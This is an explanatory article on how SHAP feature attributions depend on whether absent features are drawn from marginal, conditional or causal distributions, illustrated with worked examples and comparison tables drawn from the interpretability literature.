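# SHAP's independence assumption and what its attributions mean when features are correlated

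## What SHAP computes and where it assumes independence

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models. For a single case, such as a patient or a loan application, it gives each input feature a number, and these numbers add up to the model's prediction for that case minus its average prediction. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, and their software package of the same name is the best-known tool for computing such explanations.

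Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the model's expected output when only some of the feature values are known. That expectation is hard to compute when features are correlated, so they proposed a simpler calculation that treats the features as independent, and most implementations use it. The simpler calculation gives the same result if the features are independent, but it can change which feature gets the credit if they are correlated, as height is with weight or income with education. Researchers still disagree about whether the result is an approximation, an error or the right quantity to compute.

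Such explanations are called feature attributions. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) opens with the example of a passenger on the Titanic. Passengers in general had a 32% chance of survival, and a model predicts 67% for this one. In the attribution, being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class lowers her predicted chance and being an adult lowers it slightly.

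In a linear model, one way to calculate a feature's contribution is to multiply its coefficient by its value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the feature's value with zero. In their example, being male contributes 0 when the model codes men as 0, but −10 when an equivalent model codes men as 1. SHAP instead compares the model's output with its average output, called the base value, which does not depend on the coding.

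### Credit averaged over orders

Suppose the feature values of a case become known one at a time. Before any are known, the sensible guess at the model's output is the base value. Each new value changes the guess, and once all are known, the guess equals the actual prediction. The change each feature causes, which seems a natural measure of its contribution, depends on the order in which the values become known.

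Štrumbelj and Kononenko have a small example. A rule outputs 1 if at least one of two binary inputs is 1, and in the case at hand both are. With all four combinations equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Learning the first input raises the guess to 1, and learning the second then adds nothing. In the opposite order the second input gets the whole 1/4. Averaging over both orders gives each input 1/8. (Older methods blanked out one feature at a time and left the rest in place. Here they give both inputs zero, because either input alone keeps the output at 1.)

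This average over orders is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. Chen and colleagues describe a company whose profit v(S) depends on the set S of employees who come to work that day. In SHAP the features take the place of the employees. The value function v(S) is then the model's average output when only the features in S have their actual values. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

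φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The factorials count orders: there are |S|! ways to arrange the features that come before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those that come after it, out of M! orders in total. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, write the sum out for three features. Feature 1 gets

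- one third of v({1}) − v(∅)
- one sixth of v({1,2}) − v({2})
- one sixth of v({1,3}) − v({3})
- one third of v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3})

It comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, and in the remaining two it follows exactly one other feature.

Game theorists call the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) the marginal contribution of i, where "marginal" means "additional". The word has an unrelated meaning in statistics, where a "marginal distribution" is the distribution of some variables ignoring the others. Every version of SHAP averages marginal contributions, but only some use a marginal distribution to compute v.

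Shapley values have four properties, and no other way of dividing up v has all of them. The values add up to v of all the features minus v of none (efficiency). Two features get equal values if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither (symmetry). A feature gets zero if it adds nothing to any set (dummy). Adding two value functions adds their Shapley values, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies the values by the same constant (linearity).

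All four are properties of v, but they are easily mistaken for properties of the model f. The dummy property, for example, guarantees zero attribution to a feature whose disclosure never changes v. It doesn't guarantee zero for an unread feature, one whose value never changes the model's output when the other inputs are fixed. Disclosing an unread feature can change v if it carries information about features that do affect the output. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trace a good deal of confusion to these two functions, and Chen and colleagues likewise warn against conflating axioms about the game with axioms about the model. Shapley's uniqueness theorem determines how to divide v once someone has chosen it, but not which v to choose.

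### The definition and its two optional assumptions

Lundberg and Lee (2017) make the choice in equations 9 to 12 of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They write z for an input to the model and z_S for the values of the known features in z.

Equation 9 is the definition: v(S) = E[f(z) | z_S], the expected output of the model given the known values. Even this is a stand-in. Ideally one would run the model on z_S alone, but most models cannot run with arbitrary inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee take an expectation over what the missing inputs might be. (In a precursor, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), they called the results "expectation Shapley" values.)

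Equation 10 writes the same expectation as an average over the absent features. The known features, z_S, stay fixed, and the absent ones follow their distribution given z_S. If the known feature is a height of 190 cm and the absent one is weight, the average is over the weights of people who are 190 cm tall.

Equation 11 draws the absent features from their overall distribution, regardless of the known values. The average for the person who is 190 cm tall is now taken over everybody's weight. The equation uses an approximation sign instead of an equals sign, and Lundberg and Lee annotate the line "assume feature independence".

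Equation 12 drops the averaging and runs the model once, with every absent feature set to its mean. For a linear model, the average of the outputs equals the output at the averages, so this step adds no error beyond any introduced by equation 11. For other models the result can be quite inaccurate, and the mean may not even be a possible value. Chen and colleagues give the example of a gender variable whose mean is half female and half male, a value that no row of the data contains.

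Lundberg and Lee describe feature independence and model linearity as "two optional assumptions simplifying the computation of the expected values", so neither is part of the definition of SHAP. In a figure caption, they include dependent inputs among the cases where the order in which features are revealed matters and SHAP has to average over orders. The 2017 paper therefore defines what is now usually called conditional SHAP and offers marginal SHAP as a way to approximate it.

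This definition is hard to apply in practice. With M features there are 2^M sets S, over a million for 20 features, and each set requires the distribution of the absent features given the known ones. Aas and colleagues note that these distributions are rarely known. Estimating them from rows that match the known values soon fails. Chen and colleagues give the example of a height of 5.879 feet, which hardly anyone else in a data set will share exactly, and suggest that one could accept heights within 0.025 feet of it. This requires a definition of similarity, and the matches still run out as the number of known features grows.

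Lundberg and Lee cite four precedents for equation 11. Two are LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single prediction, and DeepLIFT, which compares a neural network's output with its output on a reference input. The other two, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (2014) and Datta, Sen and Zick's *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, already used Shapley values.

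Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 algorithm is the plainest form of the technique. It picks a random order of the features and a random second instance. It copies the explained case's values into that instance for all features that precede feature i in the order, then runs the model twice, once with the case's value of i and once with the random instance's own value. The difference between the two outputs is one sample of feature i's contribution, and the mean of many samples is the estimate. The 2010 version draws the random instances from a uniform distribution over all possible feature values, so common and rare values count equally.

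Datta and colleagues had a different reason for replacing inputs with values from a random other person in the data. They wanted to break the correlations between inputs. Their example is a moving company whose hiring system takes both gender and lifting ability as inputs, where it matters legally which of the two drives the decision. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum later used this view to argue against the 2017 definition in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019).

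### How Kernel SHAP fills in absent features

Kernel SHAP is an algorithm by Lundberg and Lee that can be used with any model. Aas and colleagues split it into two parts, only one of which involves independence.

The first part turns the numbers v(S) into Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. It chooses φ₀, φ₁, …, φ_M so that φ₀ plus the φ's of the features in S is as close as possible to v(S) over all the sets. A set of size s gets the weight (M − 1) / (C(M, s) × s × (M − s)), where C(M, s) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee prove that the solution is exactly the Shapley values. With ten features, a set with one known feature has weight 0.1 and a set with five has weight about 0.0014, so the algorithm can sample sets in proportion to their weight and skip most of the mid-sized ones. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, which forces the attributions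 to add up to the difference between v for the full set and v for the empty set. This part doesn't depend on how the features are distributed, so given the conditional v, it would return conditional SHAP.

Independence comes in with the second part, the estimate of v(S). The algorithm keeps the known values of the explained case, fills in the absent ones from a row of background data, runs the model on this spliced row, and averages the outputs over all the background rows:

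v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ f(known values of the case, absent values from background row k), for k = 1 to K

The SHAP package documentation describes this as simulating "missing" values. It suggests using the whole training set as background data for small problems, and a k-means summary or a single reference row for larger ones.

Suppose a model takes height and weight and outputs body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. We want to explain its output of 21.6 for a person who is 152 cm tall and weighs 50 kg, using four background rows. To compute v({height}), Kernel SHAP combines the person's height with the weight from each background row.

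| Background row | Output | Spliced row | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 155 cm, 52 kg | 21.6 | 152 cm, 52 kg | 22.5 |
| B: 165 cm, 62 kg | 22.8 | 152 cm, 62 kg | 26.8 |
| C: 178 cm, 76 kg | 24.0 | 152 cm, 76 kg | 32.9 |
| D: 190 cm, 92 kg | 25.5 | 152 cm, 92 kg | 39.8 |
| Average | 23.5 | | 30.5 |

The last spliced row combines a small person's height with a large person's weight. Nobody in the data has that build, and the row's output of 39.8 is far above that of any real row, but it still counts for a quarter of v({height}). The same procedure with weight fixed at 50 kg and heights taken from the background gives v({weight}) = 17.2. With a base value of 23.5, the Shapley formula then attributes +5.7 to height and −7.6 to weight.

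A rough conditional estimate uses only the rows close to the person's value for the known feature. Row A is the only one within 5 cm of the person's height or 5 kg of their weight, so v({height}) becomes 22.5 and v({weight}) becomes 20.8, and the attributions shrink to −0.1 for height and −1.8 for weight. The marginal and conditional attributions both add up to −1.9, and each pair has all four Shapley properties with respect to its own v. The marginal attributions follow the formula for the index, in which being short raises the result and being light lowers it. The conditional attribution for height is almost zero because a person of that height usually weighs about 50 kg and has an index not far from average.

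Marginal SHAP is equivalent to computing Shapley values against each background row separately, using only that row to fill in absent features, and then averaging the results. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls these comparisons single-reference games. Height gets +0.8 against row A alone and +11.1 against row D alone. The overall +5.7 averages comparisons with very different results, and a user who follows the suggestion to use a single reference row is picking one of them.

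### Three distributions for the absent features

With more than one absent feature, "assume independence" can mean two things. Suppose age is known, and height and weight are absent.

- The conditional distribution supplies the heights and weights of people of that age.
- The joint marginal distribution supplies the height and weight of a random person of any age, both from the same person.
- The product of marginals takes the height from one random person and the weight from another, so that dependence among the absent features disappears as well.

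Marginal SHAP averages over the absent features using their joint marginal distribution. This ignores any dependence between the known and absent features but preserves dependence among the absent ones.

Assuming independence can change even the base value, which is the expected output when no feature is known. Let X₁ and X₂ be binary features that are always equal and are 1 half the time, and let f = x₁·x₂. Under the joint distribution, f is 1 half the time, so the base value is 1/2. Under the product of marginals, both features are 1 only a quarter of the time, so the base value is 1/4. The attributions sum to the output minus the base value, so for the input (1, 1) they sum to 1/2 under the joint distribution and 3/4 under the product of marginals.

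Merrick and Taly work through a less symmetrical example, adapted from the moving company. A system recommends an applicant only if he is both male and a good lifter. In the data 10% of applicants are women, none of them good lifters, 40% are men who lift poorly, and 50% are men who lift well. For a man who lifts well the output is 1, and exact calculation gives these attributions:

| Source of absent values | Base value | Being male | Lifting |
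|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Joint marginal distribution | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| Product of marginals | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform over all combinations | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The rule treats its two inputs alike, but they get equal credit only under the uniform distribution. In the other rows, being male gets little credit because nearly all the applicants are male, so learning that one of them is male adds little information. The conditional and marginal results differ only slightly here, and both differ far more from the uniform result.

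If the features are independent, knowing some of them doesn't change the distribution of the rest, so every v(S) is the same under equations 10 and 11, and marginal and conditional SHAP coincide. The Shapley formula uses every set S, so justifying marginal SHAP as an approximation to the definition requires each feature to be independent of all the others taken together, which amounts to full independence. Chen and colleagues call the marginal approach the milder assumption because it requires independence only between the known and the absent features, but this is right only when each S is considered on its own. Independence guarantees that the attributions agree, but they can also agree without it. With the identical features above, both versions give the case (1, 1) attributions of 1/4 and 1/4, although v({1}) is 1 in the conditional version and 1/2 in the marginal one.

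### Competing names

Conditional SHAP is also called "observational" or "on-manifold" SHAP, and Sundararajan and Najmi call it "conditional expectations Shapley". Marginal SHAP is also called "interventional", "unconditional" or "off-manifold" SHAP. Sundararajan and Najmi's "random baseline Shapley" is equivalent to marginal SHAP when the baselines are rows of the data.

Some of the terminology is misleading. Merrick and Taly use "joint-marginal distribution" to mean the product of marginals, which is almost the opposite of what the phrase suggests. They attribute that distribution to Datta and colleagues, as do Sundararajan and Najmi. But Datta and colleagues define the replaced inputs as drawn from their joint distribution, and their estimator takes the values together from one row, so their method is a form of marginal SHAP. The other reading may have come from a looser sentence later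 in their paper, which describes interventions "drawn independently from the priors of the given input".

The term "interventional" comes from the theory of causation, where intervening on a variable means setting it by hand. Janzing and colleagues apply the term to setting the algorithm's inputs, and in that sense it corresponds to the marginal distribution. *Shapley Explanations*, an online review of these methods, reserves the term for methods that also account for a change's effects in the world. Entering a higher income on a loan form changes one input, whereas earning more may also raise the applicant's savings.

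"SHAP" can refer to the 2017 definition, the Kernel SHAP procedure, the software package or, loosely, any attribution that adds up to the prediction. Merrick and Taly list "SHAP" and "KernelSHAP" as separate methods with different results. In the hiring table above, their "SHAP" is the conditional row and their "KernelSHAP" is the joint marginal row.

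## A feature the model never reads

The dispute over SHAP is easier to see in a model that uses only one of two correlated features. When a model uses both, as a model of body mass index uses height and weight, people can reasonably disagree about how much credit each deserves. Janzing and colleagues give the smallest example, a model that takes two binary inputs and returns the first, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, the two features are always equal, and half the time both are 1.

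Suppose the model estimates whether a meeting room is in use. The input x₁ is 1 if the lamp is on, and x₂ is 1 if the light switch is in the "on" position. The model outputs 1 when the lamp is on and ignores the switch. For a room where both are on, the output we want to explain is 1. The base value is 1/2, so the attributions have to add up to 1/2.

### The attributions for a copied feature

Two features make four sets, and the two versions of SHAP disagree about only one of them.

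| Known features | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1 |
| Switch | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

When only the switch is known, marginal SHAP takes the lamp's state from a random room. The lamp is on in half of the rooms, so the average output is 1/2. Conditional SHAP takes the lamp's state from rooms where the switch is on. The lamp is on in all of them, so the average output is 1.

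In the marginal version, learning about the lamp raises v from 1/2 to 1 whether it comes before or after the switch, so the lamp gets 1/2 and the switch gets 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises v to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 1/4. For a dark room, the attributions are the same with a minus sign.

Conditional SHAP would also return (1/4, 1/4) for a model that read only the switch, because the two models give the same output for every room in the data and conditional SHAP uses only those rooms. Marginal SHAP distinguishes them, giving (1/2, 0) for one and (0, 1/2) for the other. It can do so only because it runs the models on a spliced row with the switch on and the lamp off, a combination that never occurs.

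### Setting an input by hand

Janzing and colleagues argue that (1/2, 0) is the right answer, and therefore that Lundberg and Lee's definition is wrong but their approximation is right. The argument depends on the difference between observing a variable's value and setting the variable to that value, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(X = x).

Suppose a hidden common cause influences three variables X₁, X₂ and X₃, and all three influence an outcome Y. Among cases that happen to have a high X₁, the other two will tend to have unusual values as well. The average Y in those cases reflects all three variables. If someone sets X₁ by hand, X₂ and X₃ stay as they were, and the average outcome is

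E[Y | do(X₁ = x₁)] = Σ E[Y | x₁, x₂, x₃] × p(x₂, x₃)

where the sum runs over the values of X₂ and X₃. Their distribution no longer depends on x₁. They do remain correlated with each other, which is why the argument leads to the joint marginal distribution and not to the product of marginals.

Correlated features don't always owe their correlation to a common cause, though. In the meeting room, the switch controls the lamp, so setting the switch by hand does change the lamp. To deal with such cases, Janzing and colleagues distinguish the real attributes of a thing from the inputs that the computer receives. Normally each input is a copy of the attribute. Someone who types "on" into the switch field breaks the link between that field and the real switch, but the lamp field still contains whatever the sensor measured. For any set S of inputs, it follows that

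E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, absent inputs)]

with the absent inputs drawn from their own joint distribution. The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP. It is now an exact answer to a question about the program, and it needs no assumption that the features are independent. The only causal knowledge it takes is that the inputs cause the output, which is true of any program. On this view, attempts like those of Aas and colleagues to estimate the conditional distribution more accurately make SHAP worse. (Janzing and colleagues also report numerical experiments, but these take the marginal answer as the ground truth.)

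The argument seems valid if one accepts the separation between inputs and attributes. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, two of whom had written the earlier paper with Janzing, point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) that the equality depends on this separation. They still hold that conditional SHAP misleads when it credits a feature only for its correlation with another, but they concede that marginal SHAP also has a serious problem, because it depends on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur.

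Their remedy is to intervene on the inputs as before and then discard the spliced rows that fall outside the data. This doesn't help when one feature is an exact copy of another. When only the switch is known, the method has to discard the row with the switch on and the lamp off. The only row left has both on, so v rises to 1 and the switch's attribution returns to 1/4. In this extreme case, a method can't both avoid impossible inputs and guarantee zero attribution for a feature the model never reads.

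### A dummy for which function?

Janzing and colleagues point out that the switch's 1/4 doesn't violate Shapley's dummy property, because that property is about v, and in the conditional version learning the switch's position raises v from 1/2 to 1. Sundararajan and Najmi want the property to hold for f, so that every feature the model doesn't read gets zero. Marginal SHAP satisfies this automatically, because filling in an unread feature's actual value changes none of the outputs used to compute v.

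Marginal SHAP, like conditional SHAP, fails to satisfy all of Shapley's axioms when they are restated for the model. The axiom it fails is symmetry. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. Let X₁ be 2 with probability p and X₂ be 2 with probability q. For the input (2, 2), x₁ gets 1 − p and x₂ gets 1 − q. If p and q differ, two equal inputs that the model treats alike get different credit. Conditional SHAP gives the same result here because the features are independent.

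Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure. Janzing and colleagues don't, because a value further from its average does more to move the output away from the average. Their reply is sensible, but it means they require one property to hold for f and accept another holding only for v. The axioms alone don't single out marginal SHAP, so their case for it has to rest on the causal argument.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) question whether the dummy axiom for f is desirable. They accept it for someone who wants to know what a particular model does. But someone who uses a model to learn about the data may prefer to share credit among all the features that carry the same information, because the model's choice among them is partly accidental. The meeting-room model, for example, could have predicted just as well from the switch.

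The switch's attribution of 1/4 reflects the information the switch gives about the output. A person who knows how the model works and learns only that the switch is on can predict the output with certainty. The number is misleading if taken as a description of what the program does with the switch.

### Unread features in medical data

Unlike exact copies, unread features are not rare in practice. Lasso regression, for example, fits linear models and sets many of the coefficients to exactly zero. Sundararajan and Najmi used it on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict one-year disease progression from ten features. The fitted model used only three: body mass index, blood pressure and one of six blood serum measurements. Conditional SHAP still gave the other seven non-zero attributions. Filling in absent features from a single reference input gave all seven an attribution of zero. Marginal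 SHAP would do the same, because it averages attributions computed this way.

Some of this credit may not come from correlation, because Sundararajan and Najmi estimated the conditional averages from patients whose values matched exactly. Suppose a patient's value for every feature is unique in the data. Then any single feature identifies the patient, and v jumps from the base value to the actual prediction as soon as one feature is known. Each feature comes first in equally many orderings, so all of them get the same credit, and even a column of random numbers would get a full share.

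Sundararajan and Najmi note that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data would make all ten attributions identical. They also tried counting patients as matches if their values were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, and the attributions depended on the threshold. The diabetes example shows that unread features get credit in practice, but we can't tell from it how much of the credit reflects a real relationship between the features and how much comes from having too few patients.

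Chen, Janizek and colleagues used data from 25,535 participants in a US health survey, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), from 1999 to 2014. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left body mass index (BMI) out of the model, then computed attributions for the four inputs and BMI.

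Marginal SHAP gave BMI zero importance, while conditional SHAP gave it clear importance and reduced the importance of the other features. The conditional averages came from a multivariate normal distribution with the sample's means and covariances. Under that assumption, a feature that a linear model doesn't read can get credit only if it is correlated with other features, so a column of random numbers would get close to zero. The normal distribution is an approximation, but BMI and waist circumference are obviously related.

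Conditional attributions therefore depend on which features the explanation includes, even if the model stays the same. If the meeting-room data contained nine exact copies of the lamp reading, conditional SHAP would divide the 1/2 equally among ten features, leaving the lamp with 1/20. Marginal SHAP would still give it 1/2. Chen, Janizek and colleagues think this dependence can help detect hidden proxies for a sensitive attribute, while Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor would wrongly accuse a model of using the attribute itself.

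### When the unread feature is a cause

The switch controls the lamp. If someone turns it off, the lamp goes out and the model's output falls from 1 to 0. In that sense the switch has a large effect on the prediction, although the model never reads it. Neither version of SHAP measures this effect. Marginal SHAP assigns the switch zero because it measures only the effect of changing the input fields. Conditional SHAP assigns it a nonzero value, but would assign the same value to a feature that was merely correlated with the lamp.

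*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) applies the do-operator to the real attributes instead of the model's inputs. Its value function, v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], is the same as in the argument for marginal SHAP, but the paper does not distinguish an attribute from the model input that records it. Setting a feature therefore also changes whatever that feature causes in the world.

If the switch controls the lamp, turning on the switch lights the lamp, so v({switch}) is 1. The causal Shapley values are then both 1/4, the same as for conditional SHAP. Suppose instead that the model reads the switch and ignores the lamp. Lighting the lamp with a battery doesn't move the switch, so v({lamp}) stays at 1/2. The switch gets 1/2 and the lamp gets 0.

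Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, change the averaging over orders instead. They keep the conditional value function but count only the orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry property and keeps the other three. They argue that symmetry is undesirable when one feature completely determines another, since one might then want to give all the credit to the cause. With the switch first, v rises from 1/2 to 1 once the switch is known, so the switch gets 1/2 and the lamp gets 0, the reverse of their marginal SHAP values.

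The table lists the results for the model f = x₁ at the point (1, 1).

| Method | Relationship between the features | x₁ (read) | x₂ (unread) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | Makes no difference | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | Makes no difference | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal Shapley values | X₁ causes X₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | X₂ causes X₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Causal Shapley values | A common cause influences both | 1/2 | 0 |
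| Causal Shapley values | Each influences the other | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | X₁ causes X₂ | 1/2 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | X₂ causes X₁ | 0 | 1/2 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the rows about common causes and mutual influence with obesity and sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. Suppose a model predicts hours of sleep from apnea alone. The data may look the same whether a genetic predisposition causes both conditions or each condition makes the other worse. In the first case, changing obesity would not change apnea, so obesity gets no credit. In the second, obesity gets half the credit.

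Heskes and colleagues also split each attribution into a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is the change in the average output when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the other absent features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change from the shift in that distribution. An unread feature never has a direct effect, so the switch's 1/4 is entirely indirect. Marginal SHAP contains only direct effects. Reporting the two parts separately would clear up much of the confusion about unread features, because readers could see that the model doesn't use the switch.

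### The same temperature in October and December

The difference matters most when a feature's value is ordinary overall but unusual given its cause. Heskes and colleagues use the example of bicycle rental, where season influences temperature. Suppose the model reads only temperature.

In an example with made-up numbers, the model predicts 100 more rentals for each additional degree. The average temperature is 15°C over the year, 18°C in October and 8°C in December. On a 13°C day in either month, the prediction is 200 rentals below the yearly average.

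| Method | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal Shapley values | +150 | −350 | −350 | +150 |
| Asymmetric, season first | +300 | −500 | −700 | +500 |

Marginal SHAP explains both days the same way, as colder than average. The other methods describe one as cold for October and the other as mild for December. Heskes and colleagues find these explanations more natural, because people usually explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal in the circumstances. But for someone who wants to know how the model uses its inputs, the marginal explanation is complete, because the month isn't one of them.

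Heskes and colleagues found a similar pattern with real data from Washington, D.C., using XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The temperature was about 13°C on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP attributed both predictions mainly to temperature, asymmetric values attributed them mainly to season, and causal values gave credit to both features. Season was one of this model's inputs, so it wasn't strictly a feature the model never reads. Heskes and colleagues did not test which explanation people find most useful and called for user studies.

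They do have a strong objection to asymmetric values. In one example, a model outputs 1 if its two binary inputs, X₁ and X₂, differ. The inputs are independent, and each is 1 half the time. When the output is 1, marginal, conditional and causal values all give each input 1/4. If a user declares that X₁ causes X₂, the asymmetric values become 0 for X₁ and 1/2 for X₂, even if the declared effect has zero strength. Causal values change only gradually as the effect gets stronger. With the asymmetric method, a user who is wrong about a weak causal link can therefore get a very different explanation.

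### What the user has to know

Marginal SHAP requires no knowledge of how the features influence one another, and conditional SHAP requires their joint distribution but no causal knowledge. Asymmetric values require the user to specify which features come before others, though the order can be partial. Frye and colleagues note that the user could place a single known cause first and leave the rest unordered, and with no causal information the method reduces to conditional SHAP.

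Causal Shapley values also need a partial order. Features that the user can't order form a group, and for each group the user must also decide whether the correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. In the bicycle example, Heskes and colleagues placed the time trend first, then the season variables, then the weather variables, which they treated as influencing one another. *shapr* (2025), a paper on the R and Python software package of that name, describes the same requirements for users of the two methods.

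If the user puts all features into one group, causal Shapley values are identical to marginal SHAP when the user attributes the correlations to common causes, and to conditional SHAP when the user attributes them to mutual influence. So anyone who presents either version as an account of what would happen in the world is making a rather extreme causal assumption. Janzing and colleagues avoid this assumption only because they restrict their claim to the inputs of a program.

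The data often can't settle the matter. Heskes and colleagues built their four causal structures to have exactly the same distribution of features. They add that even a complete causal diagram and unlimited data aren't always enough to calculate the effect of an intervention.

### Changing an input, an attribute or an outcome

"The effect of the switch in the meeting room" could mean three things. Marginal SHAP measures the effect of editing the switch field in the record, which is zero because the model doesn't read that field. Causal Shapley values measure the effect of the real switch on the prediction, which changes because turning on the switch lights the lamp. Neither method measures the effect of the real switch on whether the room is in use, which is zero because turning it on doesn't bring anybody into the room.

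The distinction is easy to miss when the features are things a company can change. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, part of the SHAP documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers who may or may not renew a subscription. Because they wrote the simulation, they know the true effect of every feature. They then train an XGBoost model and compare its SHAP values with those effects.

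According to the SHAP values, customers who report more bugs are more likely to renew. In the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and encountering one makes it less likely. The two are correlated because customers who need the product use it more, report more of its bugs and tend to renew. The model has no data on how much they need it. Discounts slightly increase renewals but appear to reduce them, because the simulated sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. Advertising appears to increase renewals but has no effect. Dillon and colleagues single out only one feature as a success, the state of the economy, which is independent of the other features and shares no hidden cause with renewal.

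SHAP describes the model correctly here. The model predicts more renewals when there are more bug reports, and using bug reports makes its predictions better. Causal Shapley values wouldn't solve the problem, since they also explain the model's output. Similarly, the NHANES model predicts a lower risk of death for people with a larger waist. Marginal SHAP reports this correctly, but it would be rash to conclude that gaining weight prolongs life.

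There are conditions under which changing an input does reveal a cause in the world. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, study a simple measure: switch one binary feature from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the data. They prove that the result is non-zero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

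- the model matches the conditional probabilities in the data precisely
- the independencies in the data are exactly those that the causal diagram implies
- no effects of the outcome are among the features
- there are no unobserved variables.

A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales violates the last condition if it has no data on hot weather. The measure can still find the direct causes with some kinds of unobserved causes, but it may also flag other features.

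The meeting room violates two of the conditions. People turn on the light because they are using the room, so the lamp and the switch are effects of the outcome. The lamp and the switch also always match, so no amount of data can show what would happen if they didn't.

### Observing a feature in its causal context

In many prediction problems, as in the meeting room, the outcome causes the features. For example, a doctor infers a disease from the symptoms it causes. Martin and Haufe (2026) propose a method for such cases in *cc-Shapley* ("cc" stands for "causal context").

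Their main example is a glucose test for diabetes. The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but didn't. Blood glucose depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast and on whether the patient has diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if diabetic) + random variation

In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast size is unrelated to the disease. Suppose a patient's glucose level is measured at 130. If the patient ate 20 grams of carbohydrates at breakfast, the probability of diabetes is over 99%. If the patient ate 100 grams, it is below 0.1%, because the breakfast explains the high reading. Standard Shapley values based on conditional averages therefore give large breakfasts a negative value, as if they protected against diabetes.

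This case is the reverse of the copied feature, because a good model reads the carbohydrate input even though carbohydrates alone don't help predict the disease. The misleading association between the two appears only once the glucose level is known. Statisticians call a variable with two causes, like glucose here, a collider. Collider bias is the association between the causes that arises from knowing the collider's value.

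Martin and Haufe avoid this by treating the feature in question differently from the others. They observe the feature, but set the others by hand. In the Shapley formula, the contribution of feature i to the set S becomes

E[Y | xᵢ, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)]

where Y is the real outcome and not the model's output. If someone sets the glucose level artificially, it no longer carries any information about diabetes, and knowing the breakfast doesn't help. Carbohydrates get zero. They still contribute indirectly, since they make the glucose reading more informative, but glucose gets the credit. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets zero whenever the causal diagram implies that it is unrelated to the outcome.

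They also applied the method to measurements of eight proteins, where the task was to predict the level of one, PKA. Taken alone, a high level of another protein, PKC, is associated with slightly higher PKA. Standard Shapley values gave PKC a mixed or negative role, while the new method kept its role positive. This result would be expected if the method removes collider bias, but nobody knows the correct attributions for these proteins.

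Martin and Haufe also tested causal Shapley values on the breakfast example, and carbohydrates again got a negative value. They call this result false. It is false as a statement about diabetes, but the model does lower its estimate when the same glucose level follows a larger breakfast, and someone checking the model would want to know that.

The new method can't provide this information because it doesn't use a particular model. Suppose the meeting room's switch is on exactly when people are using the room. When neither the switch nor the lamp is set by hand, each reveals whether the room is in use, which is worth 1/2. If someone sets the lamp by hand, the switch still reveals this and is still worth 1/2. If someone sets the switch by hand, the lamp shows only what that person did and is worth 0. Averaging each feature's value with and without the other set by hand gives the switch 1/2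 and the lamp 1/4. The switch gets more credit than the lamp even though the model reads only the lamp, and the attributions add up to 3/4 instead of 1/2.

The method also requires more causal knowledge than the others. The user needs a causal diagram that includes the outcome, and has to assume that there are no hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that such a diagram is usually hard to obtain and often requires expert knowledge.

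## A linear model with two correlated inputs

In the meeting-room example, the model used only one of two correlated features. Most models use both, so SHAP has to divide the credit between them. For a linear model, we can calculate this division exactly.

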